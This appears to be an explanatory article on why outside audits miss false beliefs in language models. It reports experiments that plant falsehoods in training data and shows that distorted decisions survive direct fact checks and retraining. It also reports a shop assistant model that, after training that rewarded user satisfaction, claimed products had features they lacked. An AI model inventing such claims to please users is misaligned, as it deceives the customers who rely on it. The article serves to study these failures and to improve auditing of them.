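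On MMLU, the original Qwen3.5-9B scored 77.35%, a version trained on a false capital scored 72.97%, and a version trained on the true capital scored 73.28%. The falsehood itself therefore accounts for at most about 0.3 points of the drop of more than four points. In a separate test, a truthfully trained Llama model answered all 12 factual questions correctly, then failed to give a valid answer to any of 768 decision questions.

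An outside auditor can find that a model makes bad decisions but can't tell whether a planted falsehood caused them, because the auditor usually can't train a control model that lacks the falsehood.

### A right answer doesn't guarantee a right decision

A model can pass a direct test on a fact and still make distorted decisions that involve it. After training on 500 false statements per fact instead of 1,000, the smallest Qwen model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice moved from the true capital to the false one. The corresponding number between two truthfully trained models was about three.

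After the training, the model still ranked the true capital first in these cases, but the true capital's average lead had fallen almost to zero, from 18.4 to 0.15 on a logarithmic scale. A test that records only which answer is ahead would show no change.

That direct test compares the probabilities of two answers, which an external checker can't see. Reading the written answers can reveal errors that this comparison misses. In a smaller experiment, a Llama model trained on false capitals gave 17 false answers across two kinds of prompt, and in ten of them the true capital still had the higher probability. The model named the false capital more often when asked for a full sentence (11 of 12 answers) than when asked for a city (six of 12).

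Correcting the model may not fix its decisions either. Tian and Rizoiu retrained Qwen2.5-1.5B models on the true capitals after the models had learned false ones in their place. The models then preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but in a game with eight cards they picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had never been taught the false capitals picked the right card in 88.4% of games after the same retraining. The 10.8% result comes from three runs of one small model. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones instead of replacing them, the corrected models picked the right card in 82.7% of games.

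The amount of false training text was also extreme. With 1,000 statements per fact, false documents made up about 35% of the text that the two smallest models trained on, compared with 0.001% in the medical poisoning study by Alber and colleagues. The experiments show that a model's answer to a direct question can be inconsistent with its decision, but not how often this happens in products in use.

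### A story that outlasts its number

Tian and Rizoiu's second study used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had reported taking legal action against 183 people for a range of fire offences, including 24 people charged over allegedly lighting fires on purpose.

The researchers trained small Qwen models on the false posts, on corrected versions, or on neutral text. The false passages made up 1.76% of the training. The researchers then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, giving 12 prompts to each of three models per condition. Models trained on the false posts claimed that there had been arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three after corrected training and one after neutral training. Of those 15 answers, 13 were responses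 to the ten prompts that didn't mention arson.

Only seven of the 15 answers included the original figure, 183. Others said that police had arrested 13 or 133 people for arson, so an audit that searched for "183" would have missed more than half of the answers.

To find out which part of the posts models learned the story from, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that paired each number (24 or 183) with each legal description (arrests or charges). Passages about "arrests for arson" led models to assert arrests in 58.3% of answers when the number was 24 and 66.7% when it was 183. Passages about charges never did, with either number. One model said that police had arrested 24 people for arson. The number is right but the event is wrong, so a checker that looked mainly for a matching number could pass the claim.

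A good external checker should catch most of these answers, because they state a claim that the police announcement contradicts. It would have more trouble with a decision that relied on the false story. The researchers asked the models how many people were charged, and a fixed rule compared each reply with thresholds of 50 and 100. With more training, replies of exactly 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3, but wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86. Many replies had changed to 133, which is still above both thresholds. Neutral training led to 68 wrong decisions, so the false posts caused only some of them.

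Checking more sentences can't catch an error that the model never states. One alternative is to give the model realistic tasks with known right outcomes and score its results. Another is to make the model write down the facts behind a decision so that a checker can read them. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's tests, a model with false information about capital cities correctly named Chile's currency as the peso when asked only for the currency. When asked to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then gave the euro. Asking for the capital exposed the false information but also made the final answer wrong. Only four prompts met the strict conditions for this test.

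### Claims that no public evidence settles

A verdict of "not enough evidence" can mean that the checker didn't search enough. In *Beyond Precision*, six models wrote biographies, and the retrieved evidence supported at most 14.1% of any model's claims. It contradicted far fewer claims than it left unsettled, so the low figure is probably due more to thin evidence than to widespread falsehood. More searching would help in such cases if the extra pages are reliable, but there are other claims that no search will settle.

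**Private facts.** Liang and colleagues studied an assistant in a simulated shop, where customers could see each product's price but only the assistant had the list of features. They compared a Llama-3-8b model before and after training that rewarded it for satisfying users. When the list didn't show whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, the model claimed that it did in 20.9% of answers before the training and 84.5% after. When the list showed that the product lacked the feature, the share of answers making this claim rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

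The researchers could measure this because they had the list. A checker with only the public web couldn't have told an invented feature from a real one. Claims about a company's stock, a patient's records or a user's contract need a checker with access to that information.

Errors about very recent events can get past an outside check. If a chatbot reports a death toll an hour after an earthquake, a checker may find no figure, or an earlier one that is already wrong. Saving the claim and checking it again a week later will usually show whether it was right. That works for an audit, but not for a filter, which has to accept or reject the claim before the user reads the answer.

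**Predictions.** A forecast has no truth value that anyone can look up yet, and a single outcome says little about a forecast that gives a probability. If a model says that an event has a 70% chance of happening and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been reasonable. An auditor can instead collect many forecasts and calculate the Brier score, a standard measure of their accuracy:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

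Here $f_i$ is the forecast probability, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose 70 of 100 events happen. Forecasting 70% for every event scores 0.21, while forecasting 90% scores 0.25, the same as forecasting 50%.

Vague statements can get past an outside check because they say almost nothing that could be wrong. Liang and colleagues give the example of a claim that studies suggest a product "may" improve results in "some" cases. Almost any study would support that. A more useful check is to ask which studies the claim refers to, how large the effect was and for whom, and then verify the answers.

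**Value judgements.** Liu and colleagues excluded questions with many acceptable answers from the VeriFact benchmark, such as a request for the ten best restaurants in Tokyo. This made the benchmark easier to score, but its results don't cover the advice and recommendations that many people want from chatbots. A checker can confirm that a restaurant exists, but whether it belongs in the top ten is a matter of taste. Similarly, whether a government should raise taxes depends on what people value. An auditor can still check the facts behind an opinion and have people with different views judge whether the answer treats the alternatives fairly.
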